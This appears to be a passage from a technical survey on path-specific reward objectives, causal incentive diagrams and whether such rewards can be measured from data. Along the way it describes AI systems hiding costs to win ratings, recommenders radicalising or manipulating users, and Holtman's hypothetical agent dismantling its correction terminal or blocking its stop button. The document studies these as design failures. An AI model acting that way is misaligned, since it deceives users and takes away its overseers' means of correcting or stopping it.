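Suppose a saver asks her bank's chatbot whether to move her money into a new account. One answer gives the interest rate and mentions a penalty for early withdrawals. The other has the same length, layout and tone, but leaves out the penalty and adds that most careful savers have already switched. A rater who doesn't know about the penalty finds the second answer more reassuring and chooses it. Even a reward model with no length bias learns to score it higher, and a chatbot trained on that score learns to reassure people by hiding costs.

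The false reassurance caused the rater's choice, so it isn't a spurious feature to remove under Yang and colleagues' definition, which covers only features that don't cause that choice. A reward model that tracks the causes of people's choices more accurately may even reward this answer more reliably. Srivastava and colleagues define the relevant features by true quality, so their method could catch the problem, but only if the language model that writes the examples accounts for hidden drawbacks and has information about this one.

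A path-specific objective could handle this case the same way as the false booking in the previous section, by calculating the reward from the belief the saver would have had after an answer that mentions the penalty. But this wouldn't remove length bias. If a padded answer scores higher without changing what anyone believes, the extra reward doesn't pass through the excluded variable, so the chatbot still receives it.

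### When length matters

The diagrams assume that each feature is either relevant or not. But length is often a by-product of something relevant, such as completeness, and sometimes it is what the user asked for. If a user asks for a summary in under 50 words, the score from a reward model that ignores length can't reflect whether the summary meets that limit.

The direction of the bias also varies. In Yang and colleagues' maths data, the competing reward models gave longer solutions lower scores. *UNMASK* (2026), which searches datasets for such shortcuts, found that length and formatting are signs of a rejected answer in one part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark. A fixed bonus or penalty for length would therefore help on some tasks and hurt on others.

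Wang and colleagues found that making a reward model rely less on style can make it less accurate when the better answer also has the fancier style. They estimated how each training comparison affected the model's errors, then reweighted the comparisons to reduce its reliance on style. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on hard cases, where the worse answer had the fancier style, but fell by an average of 14.0 points on easy cases, where style and correctness agreed. On easy cases with harmless prompts that sound dangerous, it fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent. The right response to these prompts is a full answer and the wrong one is a refusal, so the right one is usually longer. They traced most of the damage to a small group of training comparisons in which the losing answer was a short refusal. Setting separate targets for five kinds of prompt reduced the average drop on easy cases to 5.6 points,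 but the gain on hard cases shrank to 10.2 points and accuracy on a second benchmark fell by 4.3 points.

Attempts to separate relevant features from superficial ones can also fail because changing one may change the other, as Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge. Their theoretical result assumes that relevant features never cause superficial ones, which excludes the ordinary case of an answer that is longer because it is more complete. Pairing two answers with an unrelated question and labeling them as tied avoids some of this trouble, because it requires no rewriting and doesn't train the reward model to treat length as irrelevant to the original question.

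Another option is to ask raters for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) collects a short reason with each comparison, such as "avoids collisions", and trains the reward model to score behaviour mainly on features related to that reason. When the misleading correlations changed between training and testing, the model's accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of the baselines. The tests compared recorded sequences of an agent's behaviour, not chatbot answers. A rater might also sincerely give a superficial reason, such as "reassuring" for preferring the bank's second answer.

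## Why can an agent still change what its reward ignores?

Cutting a path out of the reward removes the agent's incentive to change a variable, but the agent may still change it as a side effect. For example, a recommender's posts may still change users' opinions even if its reward ignores them. Whether this is safe depends on how the variable changes when the agent isn't trying to influence it.

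### Stability

Farquhar and colleagues call a variable stable if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. A path-specific objective suits stable variables because it removes the agent's reason to look for the right spots.

They also draw a parallel with computing, where a secure system withstands attackers and a safe one withstands ordinary use. Suppose a website makes users type "Delete my_repo" before it erases their code. This prevents accidents but doesn't hinder an attacker, who can type the phrase too. A secret password would help against both. Path-specific objectives work best for variables that are safe in this sense but not secure.

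One example of ordinary behaviour harming a variable shows that the variable isn't stable, but harmless examples can't prove that it is. By definition, some sequence of actions can harm a manipulable variable, and an agent might carry it out while pursuing something else. Stability is therefore a matter of degree and depends on what the agent is likely to do.

Farquhar and colleagues think stability is a reasonable assumption for things a designer can isolate, such as the program that computes the reward. They suggest it may also hold for political views, since most people can think critically and already face pressure from many sources. The argument about political views is less convincing for someone who gets most of her news from one recommender, because the recommender controls which pressures reach her. In their own simulation, users' interests drifted even when the recommendations were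 random.

The earlier methods they unified, such as decoupled approval, depend on the same assumption. Carey wrote in 2024 that it was still an open question when the variables in his examples, including users' opinions, would withstand unintentional influence.

### By-products that raise reward

Stability fails if the content that most interests a user, given her current views, also radicalises her. Suppose with her original opinions she would click on a radicalising video with probability 0.5 and on a calmer one with probability 0.4. Under a path-specific objective, the recommender compares only these two probabilities, so it shows the radicalising video. It has an impact incentive on her opinions but no control incentive.

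An agent's effect on what its reward ignores can build up. Suppose we place political views on a scale, and a user who starts at 0 is always most interested in videos one point more extreme than her own view. Each video she watches moves her to its position. If the objective holds her opinion at its current value each time it scores a video, the recommender picks a video at 1, then one at 2, and after ten videos she is at 10, even though the recommender was never rewarded for moving her. If the objective uses her original opinion throughout, the recommender keeps picking videos at 1 and she stays there, but it also ignores any new tastes she develops on her own.

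Koen Holtman describes a physical version in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021). An agent makes paperclips, and people can correct its reward function through an input terminal. Holtman cuts the paths from the terminal's future signal to the reward the agent plans for, so the agent gains nothing by changing the signal. But the terminal is made of metal, so the agent might still take it apart for spare parts or turn it into paperclips. Holtman proposes putting the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a supply of metal nearby that is easier to get. This makes the agent less likely to destroy the terminal, without changing its reward.

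He calls the incentive that the cut removes "direct" and those that remain "indirect". In another of his examples, the agent plans as though its stop button had no effect on it, so it has no direct reason to protect itself from the button. But it might threaten people into helping it make paperclips. The threats would work better if nobody could reach the button, so the agent might block access to the button first.

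*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) gives evidence that unintended influence can last. In a large randomized field experiment, a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The recommender learned from users' responses, and the platform became more engaging even after the campaign ended. Because the campaign set off the change, the experiment did not test the recommender's incentives. But a path-specific objective that takes users' current preferences as its default would probably have followed the same change.

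### Two swords

In the radicalisation example, the recommender may have a perfectly accurate model of its users. Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman's 2021 counterexample concerns an agent with a model learned from data.

A mobile game sells weapons, and an AI system chooses each new player's first opponent. It can choose a stronger player with an expensive weapon, so that the newcomer loses, blames her weapon and buys the expensive one. To discourage this, the designer applies the remedy that Carey and colleagues suggested for recommenders. The reward is now the purchases the system would predict if the newcomer still ranked the weapons as she did before the match.

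Suppose the shop sells a longsword for $5 and a flashy sword for $20 (the prices are only for illustration). The swords are equally good, and the newcomer knows this. The system can choose between two equally skilled opponents, one with each sword. In the diagram, the match affects her purchases only through her ranking of the weapons and her skill with them. The remedy then works as follows:

1. Either match teaches her the same thing about fighting with swords, so her skill doesn't depend on the opponent.
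2. Losing to the longsword leaves her ranking unchanged, while losing to the flashy sword convinces her that it is better.
3. She therefore spends $5 after the first match and $20 after the second, and an ordinary agent chooses the opponent with the flashy sword.
4. With her ranking held at its original value, she would buy the cheaper sword after either match. Both matches score $5, so the agent gains nothing from the manipulative one.

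Step 4 requires predicting what a player with some sword skill and the original ranking will buy. The system can learn this from its data, because every match against the longsword produces such a player. As with the push in the ice cream example, the agent is now indifferent between the two matches, so it could still choose the manipulative one.

### A sword and a mace

Suppose an equally flashy mace replaces the flashy sword and is also no better than the longsword. Fighting with a mace requires different skills, and a player who loses to someone using one starts to learn those skills. The match therefore changes both her ranking and her skill.

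To score the match against the mace, the system has to predict what a player with mace skills and the original ranking would buy. No such player ever appears in its data. Two models fit all the data it has, one in which purchases depend on ranking and one in which they depend on skill.

| Opponent's weapon | Skill gained | Ranking afterwards | Actual purchase | Prediction with original ranking, if ranking drives purchases | Prediction with original ranking, if skill drives purchases |
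|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Both equal | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Mace | Mace | Mace better | $20 | $5 | $20 |

Holding the ranking fixed works if the system learns the first model. If it learns the second, the system goes on matching newcomers against the mace, because that model doesn't use the ranking.

Armstrong and Gorman trace the problem to mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For ranking $R$ and skill $K$, it is

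$$I(R;K) = \sum_{r,k} P(r,k)\,\log_2 \frac{P(r,k)}{P(r)\,P(k)}$$

Suppose the system uses each opponent half the time. With the two swords, skill is always the same, so the mutual information is 0. With the mace, each variable determines the other, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two binary variables.

They argue that a weaker link can also cause problems. The skills that players pick up in manipulative matches tend to correlate with high spending. Holding the ranking fixed may weaken that correlation, but there is no general reason for it to disappear. The argument is informal, and they did not test it on a trained system.

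The usual ways of choosing between models don't help here. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* discusses a similar problem, in which a model predicts all past observations perfectly while ignoring the agent's actions. Holtman expects a preference for simpler models, together with some random exploration, to usually rule such models out. But the two models of the weapon shop are equally simple, since each uses one variable. Choosing opponents at random doesn't distinguish them either, because every match against the mace changes both skill and ranking. The designer would need another source of data, such as a tutorial that teaches players to use a mace without making it look superior.

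The second model might also be true. Players may buy the mace because they have learned to use it, whatever they think of it. In that case, the system is using a route that the designer left open, and she has to decide whether teaching people to use expensive weapons is an acceptable way to sell them.

### Combinations that almost never occur

With enough data, the system will find a few players who lost to the mace and kept their original ranking. If this happens once in 10,000 matches, a million matches against the mace will yield 100 such players. These players are unlikely to be typical. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because she likes how it looks. If most of the 100 are like her, the system will predict a $20 purchase for everyone and choose the mace again. If they are unusual in some other way, the system may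 do something else the designer didn't expect.

Armstrong and Gorman's version of the remedy shares a flaw with Armstrong's earlier formula, because it conditions on the excluded variable instead of setting it. The system estimates the counterfactual purchases $U^c$ after match $p$ from

$$P(U^c = u \mid \pi = p, R_0 = r_0) = P(U = u \mid \pi = p, R = r_0)$$

where $R_0$ is the original ranking. The right-hand side describes players whose ranking really did stay at $r_0$, and after a match against the mace these are the odd ones.

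The problem does not arise when the excluded variable is a future random event that is independent of everything the agent does, because fixing its value creates no strange combinations.

### The replies

Carey and colleagues partly anticipated the objection in a 2020 paper. They warned that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable can act as its "proxy". Mace skills are such a proxy for a high opinion of maces.

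Everitt, one of the paper's authors, agreed that an agent may influence a variable on which it has no control incentive, especially if the variable and the reward are statistically dependent. He said the concept describes the agent's instrumental goals, meaning the things it influences as a means to reward. The authors renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to stress this. The version by Everitt and colleagues also states that the concept leaves out side effects of the optimal policy.

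Armstrong answered that the danger goes beyond side effects, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The weapon shop example supports this. A recommender that radicalises people as a by-product would switch to a calm video if that video drew more clicks from users with their original opinions. But a matching system with the skill-based model favours the matches that lead to the most spending, which are the ones that manipulate players most effectively. Everitt accepted that there might be subtleties here.

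Holtman defended the construction but preferred to say that it suppresses an incentive rather than removes one. He also objected to the diagram, which had no arrow between skill and ranking, even though the argument depended on a link between them, and no direct arrow from the match to purchases. A match could directly affect purchases if, for example, an opponent won and stole everything the newcomer owned, so that she had to buy replacements.

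In Holtman's redrawn diagram, the designer can hold skill and ranking at their original values, which removes the control incentive on both. This also makes prediction easier, because that combination is common among players who haven't had their first match. But the direct arrow remains, so the system could still earn more reward, though only by choosing opponents who rob newcomers.

The designer could exclude that route too, and then the next one she notices. Holtman points out that each exclusion makes the system worse at raising purchases, and that choosing opponents at random would be a simpler way to achieve the same end. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the more general point that deleting every reward from the diagram always makes the agent indifferent, but also useless.

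The theorem about control incentives still holds, because it concerns agents that are optimal in a given causal model. But the designer can't infer from a missing arrow in their diagram how a system that learned its own model will behave. The designer also has to check that no permitted variable acts as a proxy for the excluded one. Even then, the problem of the radicalising video remains, because it can arise even when the model is correct.

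### Adding a penalty

A designer could combine the two approaches by crediting the recommender only for clicks that don't depend on changed opinions, and also charging it for changing them:

$$\text{clicks with default opinions} \;-\; \lambda\,\delta(W, W')$$

Here $W$ is the user's actual opinion, $W'$ is her opinion under a baseline, $\delta$ is the distance between them and $\lambda$ sets the weight.

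The main advantage of combining the path constraint with a penalty is that the penalty can be smaller. In the cat and panda example, pandas got 1.031 more clicks than cats. A penalty on its own would have to subtract more than that from the panda line-up's reward on average, which is more than any single post can add. It would therefore suppress almost anything that changed a user's mind as much as the pandas did. With the path constraint, cats already score higher than pandas, and the penalty has to deal only with by-products. A penalty slightly above 0.1 makes the recommender choose the calmer video over the radicalising one.

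But if that penalty treats both changes of opinion as equally large, it would also suppress the earlier section's accurate article about a new tax, which beat a celebrity story by 0.1 clicks. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) identifies distinguishing between negative, neutral and positive side effects as one of the main difficulties for such penalties. The path constraint doesn't help distinguish between them.

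The choice of distance matters too. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* measures how much more users enjoy the chosen items with their actual preferences $u^{\pi}$ than they would with "safe" preferences $u^{\text{safe}}$:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t^{\pi} - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the item the user picks at step $t$. If a designer subtracts $\lambda D$ from total engagement, the recommender maximises

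$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\lambda)\; x_t \cdot u_t^{\pi} + \lambda\; x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

At $\lambda = 1$, only the safe preferences count, so the objective is very close to a path-specific one. Adding this penalty to a path constraint would therefore do little about a radicalising video that users would have liked anyway. A penalty for by-products has to measure the change of opinion directly.

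The same paper tested its penalty on simulated users. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed their preferences towards a single point. A short-sighted recommender, which had no incentive to plan such changes, pushed them the same way but less far. On the paper's measure of unwanted shifts, the long-term recommender did 35 per cent worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40 per cent worse than a recommender trained with the penalty. The last comparison favours the penalised recommender, because it was trained to avoid the kind of shift that the measure detects. The short-sighted recommender's result is better evidence that influence can persist without an incentive to plan it.

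Carey recommends a penalty when the designer has a clear idea of how the variable should behave. His example is a platform where political content creators, not the recommender, are drawing users into extremism, and the designer wants the recommender to counteract them. A path constraint gives the recommender no reason to do this, but a penalty does, through the control incentive described earlier. The designer therefore has to trust both her baseline and the means the recommender might use to keep users near it.

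Carey also mentions quantilisation, which limits how far the agent's whole policy can depart from a trusted one. Quantilisation doesn't reward the agent for keeping any particular variable unchanged, and the designer doesn't have to list the variables that matter. But the agent can still cause any harm that the trusted policy causes, and a tight limit means it can't do much better than that policy at its task.

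## Can a path-specific reward be measured from data?

A path-specific reward depends on things that never happen, such as how a user would respond to panda posts if she held the opinion that cat posts would have given her. A designer can calculate this reward if she wrote the causal model herself, but if she has to estimate it from data, even perfect experiments may leave several values possible.

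### One user, two worlds

To compute the objective, we need the average of $Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}$, the user's clicks under action $x$ with the opinion she would have had under the default $x^*$. We can observe that opinion only by giving her the default, and then we can't see how she would have responded to $x$. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) call such quantities "cross-world" in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, because they give one action two values for the same person.

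We can sometimes recover the average by combining two groups of users. One group gets the default, which shows how common each opinion $z$ would be. The other gets $x$, which shows how people with each opinion respond to it:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}\right] = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x, z]\; P(z \mid x^*)$$

This "mediation formula" comes from Pearl. It assumes that the random noise behind opinions is independent of the noise behind clicks. The data must also include some users who hold each opinion after seeing $x$, and the weapon shop in the previous section had hardly any such users.

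Experiments on the two variables can't fully check the independence assumption. Robins and colleagues imagine a region where people can buy ivermectin, a drug for river blindness that sometimes causes an eye-damaging immune reaction. A trial assigns the drug at random and gives participants access to a clinic that treats the reaction. We want to know how much the clinic would help people who choose for themselves whether to take the drug.

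The people who would buy the drug are also the most willing to accept treatment at the clinic. The formula assigns them the average trial participant's benefit, so it understates the clinic's benefit to them. This error doesn't show up in either group, because willingness doesn't affect who gets the drug in the trial, and people outside the trial have no clinic to use. The formula is therefore wrong even though experiments on the clinic and the drug would confirm every prediction the simple diagram makes about them.

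### The recanting witness

Even with independent noise, some path-specific effects are not identifiable, meaning that no set of experiments determines them. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl illustrate this with the AIDS drug AZT in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (2005). In their simplified model, AZT can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, and patients take painkillers for headaches. Everything except the headaches directly affects survival.

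Suppose we want the effect of AZT on survival if each patient took only the antibiotics she would have taken without AZT. Her pneumonia then has to take two values, the one it would have with AZT for its effect on her survival and the one it would have without AZT for its effect on her antibiotics. The same question about painkillers does not raise this difficulty, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so we can give headaches their no-AZT value throughout.

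In general, the effect of $X$ on $Y$ is not identifiable from experiments if some variable $W$, other than $X$, has all three of these:

- a permitted path from $X$ to $W$
- a permitted path from $W$ to $Y$
- an excluded path from $W$ to $Y$.

Avin and colleagues named such a variable a recanting witness, because it changes its story depending on which path it is on. If there is no such variable and each variable has its own independent noise, the effect is identifiable. In that case, the designer could get the same effect by cutting only arrows that leave the action itself. (Farquhar and colleagues restate the theorem with an extra "no" that reverses it, although they then apply it correctly.)

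### Two models that fit every experiment

Data can be insufficient to determine a path-specific reward, as in the following example. A website chooses between two page layouts, $A = 0$ and $A = 1$. Let $W$ be the subject a user reads about, sport (0) or politics (1), and let $Z$ be the subject she comes to prefer. She always prefers what she has read about, so $Z = W$. There is also a link to the other subject. She clicks it ($Y = 1$) if $W$ and $Z$ differ and doesn't ($Y = 0$) if they match, so $Y = W \oplus Z$, where $\oplus$ means XOR. The designer excludes the route through $Z$.

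Let $e$ be a fair coin toss for each user, and consider two models of how layout affects reading:

$$\text{Model 1: } W = e \qquad\qquad \text{Model 2: } W = e \oplus A$$

In model 1, the layout makes no difference to anyone. In model 2, every user reads about the opposite subject if the layout changes. Either way, half of the users read about sport and half about politics under each layout, and the two models agree on every experiment:

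| What the experimenter sets | Result in both models |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only the layout | Half read about each subject, and nobody clicks the link |
| Reading | Preference matches it, and nobody clicks |
| Preference | Half read about each subject, and those whose reading doesn't match click |
| Reading and preference | Users click if the two differ |

Setting the layout as well as reading or preference changes nothing in the last three rows. Now take layout 0 as the default and score layout 1. The user's reading takes its value under layout 1, while her preference takes its value under layout 0:

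$$Y = W_1 \oplus Z_0 = W_1 \oplus W_0$$

In model 1 this is $e \oplus e = 0$. In model 2 it is $(e \oplus 1) \oplus e = 1$. The default scores 0 in both, so the path-specific effect of layout 1 is 0 in model 1 and 1 in model 2. An agent rewarded for clicks should be indifferent in model 1 and choose layout 1 in model 2, but no experiment can distinguish the two models.

Experiments show how often each value of $W$ occurs under each layout, but not whether the same people read about politics under both, because each user sees only one layout at a time. Avin and colleagues prove their theorem in the same way, using two models that give the same results in every experiment but different values for the effect.

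### Why longer tasks have this problem

The three-variable diagram of posts, opinion and clicks has no recanting witness, since the designer cuts only an arrow that leaves the posts. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this changes when effects last for more than one step. In their general diagram, the agent's first action affects the robust state $S_1$, which then affects the reward along two routes:

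$$A_0 \to S_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \quad \text{(permitted)}$$
$$A_0 \to S_1 \to Z_2 \to R_2 \quad \text{(excluded)}$$

In the simulated recommender, for example, loyalty was robust and interests were delicate. A loyal user visits more often, so she clicks more, but she also sees more posts that change her interests. To score a set of posts, we need to work out her visits from her loyalty under those posts, and her interests from her loyalty under the default.

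This problem can arise even in environments where the robust state never directly affects the delicate one, because the agent acts again at the next step. If it shows different posts to loyal users, and posts change interests, then loyalty affects interests through the agent's own behaviour, which makes loyalty a recanting witness again.

### Replaying the same chance events

Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, describe the experiment this measurement would require. It would apply the default action, record the intermediate variable, return each person to her earlier state, and then apply the other action with that variable set to its recorded value. Such an experiment is rarely possible with people, and it is impossible if the outcome is death.

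A designer can measure a path-specific reward in a simulator by running both actions from the same saved state with the same random numbers. Each random number must stay matched to its event. If one action makes the program draw an extra number, every later event in that run may get a number meant for a different event.

The result is exact for the simulator's own causal model, which may not be the real one. Both models of the website reproduce everything anyone could observe, yet they give different scores. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) warn that many researchers pick one structural causal model that fits the transition probabilities and treat its counterfactuals as fact. The usual choice is the Gumbel-max model, which adds random noise to the log-probability of each possible next state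 and picks the state with the highest total. With the same noise and probabilities, it always picks the same state. It would therefore give layout 1 a score of 0, even if model 2 were true.

A simulator solves the problem when its rules are the real rules, as in a video game or a researcher's own toy environment. When a company fits a simulator to user data, the data only partly determine the answer, and the rest depends on how the programmer chose to model the noise.

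### Assumptions about the missing link

A designer could instead make an explicit assumption about how a variable's two values relate. Robins and Richardson consider two such assumptions. The first is that the values are independent, so knowing what someone would read under layout 0 doesn't help predict what she would read under layout 1. The second is that one value determines the other. For a continuous variable such as blood pressure, this holds if a treatment changes everyone's blood pressure but keeps their ranking the same.

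Each assumption makes the effect identifiable, but they lead to different formulas. On the website, independence means that $W_0$ and $W_1$ differ for half of the users, so layout 1 scores 0.5. If users keep their order, $W_0$ and $W_1$ are equal and layout 1 scores 0. Neither assumption restricts what we would observe, so we cannot use the data to choose between them. Robins and Richardson advise against adopting either just to get an answer.

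Avin and colleagues note that path-specific effects can be identifiable in linear models even with a recanting witness. But the assumption that a user's clicks respond linearly to everything is also strong, and it would rule out the XOR in this example.

### Settling for a range

Bounds give the lowest and highest values that fit the data. For one variable in between, with two possible values, and a yes-or-no outcome, Robins and colleagues give bounds that don't need independent noise:

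$$\sum_z \max\{0,\; P(z \mid x^*) + P(Y{=}1 \mid x,z) - 1\} \;\le\; P(Y_{x,Z_{x^*}}{=}1) \;\le\; \sum_z \min\{P(z \mid x^*),\; P(Y{=}1 \mid x,z)\}$$

Suppose half of all users would like politics under the default feed. Under a new feed, users would click with probability 0.9 if they liked politics and 0.2 if they didn't. The mediation formula gives $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$, but the bounds are 0.4 and 0.7. The upper bound applies if the users who would like politics under the default feed are also the ones whom liking it would most easily lead to click.

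A range can be enough to choose an action. If the new feed's true value is between 0.4 and 0.7 and the default feed gets 0.3 clicks per user, the new feed is better. If the default gets 0.5, the bounds don't show which feed is better. For layout 1 on the website, the bounds are useless because the two models already produce scores of 0 and 1, the lowest and highest possible.

Bounds are harder to use in long tasks. According to Lally and colleagues, bounds on counterfactuals in Markov decision processes tend to be loose, or to run from 0 to 1, and the uncertainty compounds over successive steps. Calculating the bounds directly also takes an enormous amount of computation, because a complete account of the noise must specify which state would follow every action in every state. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are $10^{40}$ such accounts.

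*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) replaces that calculation with short formulas when the transition probabilities are known. Lally and colleagues extended the formulas to probabilities estimated from limited data. Both methods narrow the bounds by adding assumptions. One assumption is that an outcome would have been different only if the change of action made some other outcome relatively more likely. On the website, the layout doesn't alter the probabilities, so this assumption rules out model 2, even though no data rule it out. The bounds also cover the effect of changing an action through all its routes, so a designer would still have to adapt them to an objective that excludes some routes.

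### Splitting the action

Robins and Richardson develop another approach from an example of Pearl's. Suppose we want to know how smoking would affect heart attacks if it didn't change blood pressure. Assume that nicotine affects the heart only by raising blood pressure, and that nothing else in a cigarette affects blood pressure. Then this cross-world question has the same answer as the ordinary question of how many smokers would have heart attacks if they switched to nicotine-free cigarettes. A trial can check the answer once such cigarettes exist.

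A recommender's posts might split in a similar way, into headlines and articles. If headlines attract clicks and only the articles change opinions, an experimenter could isolate the direct route by pairing the new headlines with the default articles and counting clicks. This would fail if people also formed opinions from headlines.

Splitting doesn't make an effect measurable if it has a recanting witness. Suppose stress affects both blood pressure and the heart, and both nicotine and the rest of the cigarette affect stress. If a woman smoked nicotine-free cigarettes, her stress level might match neither her level as an ordinary smoker nor her level as a non-smoker. A trial could still measure what happens to her, but not the path-specific effect, which uses those two levels. Robins and colleagues prove that the two approaches are otherwise closely linked. On the website there is nothing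 to split, because the layout has only one arrow, into reading.

The trial's answer may be more useful to a designer, since it predicts the result of something she could do. But she has to find a way to split the agent's action into parts she can vary separately, and a recommender that chooses among finished videos may have no such parts.

### Removing the incentive with a rough estimate

A designer who only wants to remove the agent's control incentive doesn't need accurate estimates of the delicate variables. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their ways of estimating these variables will sometimes be inaccurate, but all these methods remove the incentive, provided that the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's action. On the website, the designer could pretend that everybody prefers sport. Layouts 0 and 1 would then both score 0.5 in both models. The score could be a very inaccurate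 measure of the path-specific effect, but the agent would gain nothing by changing anyone's preferences.

Two of the three baselines draw the delicate variables at random from a forecast, rather than computing the value each user would have had with the same noise. The forecast starts from the current state, so the agent can still use a coin toss it has already seen. Only later chance events get a fresh draw. Using a forecast avoids the cross-world problem, because a designer can learn how often each value occurs without knowing which values go together. However, it changes what the objective measures.

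Statisticians use a similar substitution in medicine. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* tests how much it matters by comparing the original effects with versions that use a random draw, in 320 simulated settings across four scenarios. Depending on the scenario, the two versions had opposite signs in 5 to 43 per cent of cases, and their rankings of the paths differed in 15 to 56 per cent. Disagreement depended strongly on the correlation between the variable's two values, which no one can observe. The simulated effects were deliberately non-linear and helped some people while harming others, so these rates may not be typical. The two versions are identical when the outcome is linear and the variables in between don't interact.

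A poor estimate can also make the agent choose badly without giving it an incentive to manipulate. Suppose the designer in the cat and panda example estimates that users with their original opinion click on a panda post with probability 0.6, when the true probability is 0.4. Five panda posts then score 1.383 against 0.969 for cats, so the recommender shows pandas and changes users' opinions. Any estimate above 0.5 has this result.

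## Who draws the diagram, and what if it is wrong?

Even a very inaccurate estimate of users' opinions can remove a recommender's incentive to change them, but only if the diagram correctly shows how posts lead to clicks. Somebody has to choose the diagram's variables, work out the arrows between them and decide which routes the agent may use, and a mistake in any of these steps can leave the incentive in place.

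### Choosing the variables

Suppose a post can raise a user's later clicks in two ways. It can teach her about a subject, so that she follows more articles on it, or it can win her over to one side, so that she clicks on whatever that side publishes. The designer wants to reward teaching but not persuasion. With separate variables for knowledge and opinion, she can treat the two routes differently:

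$$\text{posts} \to \text{knowledge} \to \text{clicks} \quad \text{(permitted)}$$
$$\text{posts} \to \text{opinion} \to \text{clicks} \quad \text{(excluded)}$$

If her diagram has a single variable called "state of mind", there is only one route, and she must permit or exclude all of it. Suppose an explainer and a slanted post each get 0.3 clicks directly. The explainer adds 0.2 later clicks through knowledge, and the slanted post adds 0.3 through opinion.

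| Diagram | Score of explainer | Score of slanted post | The recommender shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables, only knowledge permitted | 0.5 | 0.3 | The explainer |
| One variable, permitted | 0.5 | 0.6 | The slanted post |
| One variable, excluded | 0.3 | 0.3 | Either |

Merging also makes interventions ambiguous. In an example from *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025), a model groups two plans together as "cheap", so setting the plan to "cheap" doesn't specify which one applies. Setting a user's state of mind to "changed" is ambiguous in the same way, because the effect on her clicks depends on whether she learned something or changed sides. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) shows that a causal model that predicts interventions correctly may no longer do so after it is simplified.

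Splitting the variable also causes trouble, because people change their opinions when they learn things. The diagram therefore needs an arrow from knowledge to opinion, and the designer has to decide whether to reward clicks that result from those changes in opinion. If she excludes them but still rewards the other effects of knowledge, knowledge becomes a recanting witness, and experiments can no longer determine the reward.

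Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, recommend variables that we know how to measure and set. They add that no value of one variable should rule out a value of another. Variables for a user's knowledge and opinions can easily break this rule. A user who knows that a tax applies only to companies can't also think that she will have to pay it.

### Finding the arrows

Learning arrows from data is called causal discovery. If users who read about politics also have strong opinions, the reading may cause the opinions, the opinions may cause the reading, or something else may cause both. An experiment can show which explanation is right. In a simple procedure described by Kenton and colleagues, the experimenter holds every variable fixed except two, changes one of those, and draws an arrow if the other responds. With ten yes-or-no variables, trying every combination would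 take 5,120 experiments, although there are faster methods. A designer also can't set a real user's opinion directly.

Discovery without experiments is much less reliable. *FoundCause* (2026) includes results on real pairs of variables, where the task is to identify which one is the cause. Two specialised methods each got 60.3 per cent of the pairs right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Their scores were close to 70 per cent when some pairs were weighted more heavily. *CausalArena* (2026) tested methods on 13 real datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding true arrows and penalises false ones. Two of the methods averaged 0.28 and 0.26, while a baseline that orders the variables randomly averaged 0.20.

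*Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (2026) points out that most of the evidence for causal discovery methods comes from data whose causal structure is known by construction, such as simulator output. The methods often assume that no hidden variable causes two of the observed ones, and observational data can't generally confirm that.

A reinforcement-learning agent has an advantage here, because each of its actions is a small experiment. Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks (2025), in *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization*, give the example of an agent that earns reward for pulling a lever to open a door. A light comes on when the door is open, so an ordinary agent may conclude that the light brings reward. An agent that learns a causal graph can notice that, once it knows whether the door is open, the light doesn't improve its prediction of the reward.

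In a simulation of this kind, all three trained agents earned about 19 points per run. When the researchers held the "light" variable at zero, an agent with an ordinary learned model dropped to 16.96, while the one with a causal graph stayed at 19.05. But people had already told that agent which variables to consider. The method also can't reliably identify an arrow if a hidden variable affects both of the variables it connects.

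Causal representation learning tries to recover the variables as well, from raw data such as images or text, usually by comparing environments in which something has changed. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) proves that, in linear systems that meet its assumptions, as many environments as hidden variables are enough to recover the graph. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, reduce this to a logarithmic number of interventions. The experimenter need not know which variables each intervention changed, and the guarantee holds for limited data.

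Even in the best case, the variables come without names. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes that case as

$$Z_j = \psi_j\big(Z^*_{\pi(j)}\big)$$

Here $Z^*$ are the true variables, $Z$ the learned ones, $\pi$ shuffles their order, and each $\psi_j$ is an invertible change of scale. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) likewise treats exact recovery as rarely the right target, because relabelling and rescaling can leave the learned mechanisms unchanged.

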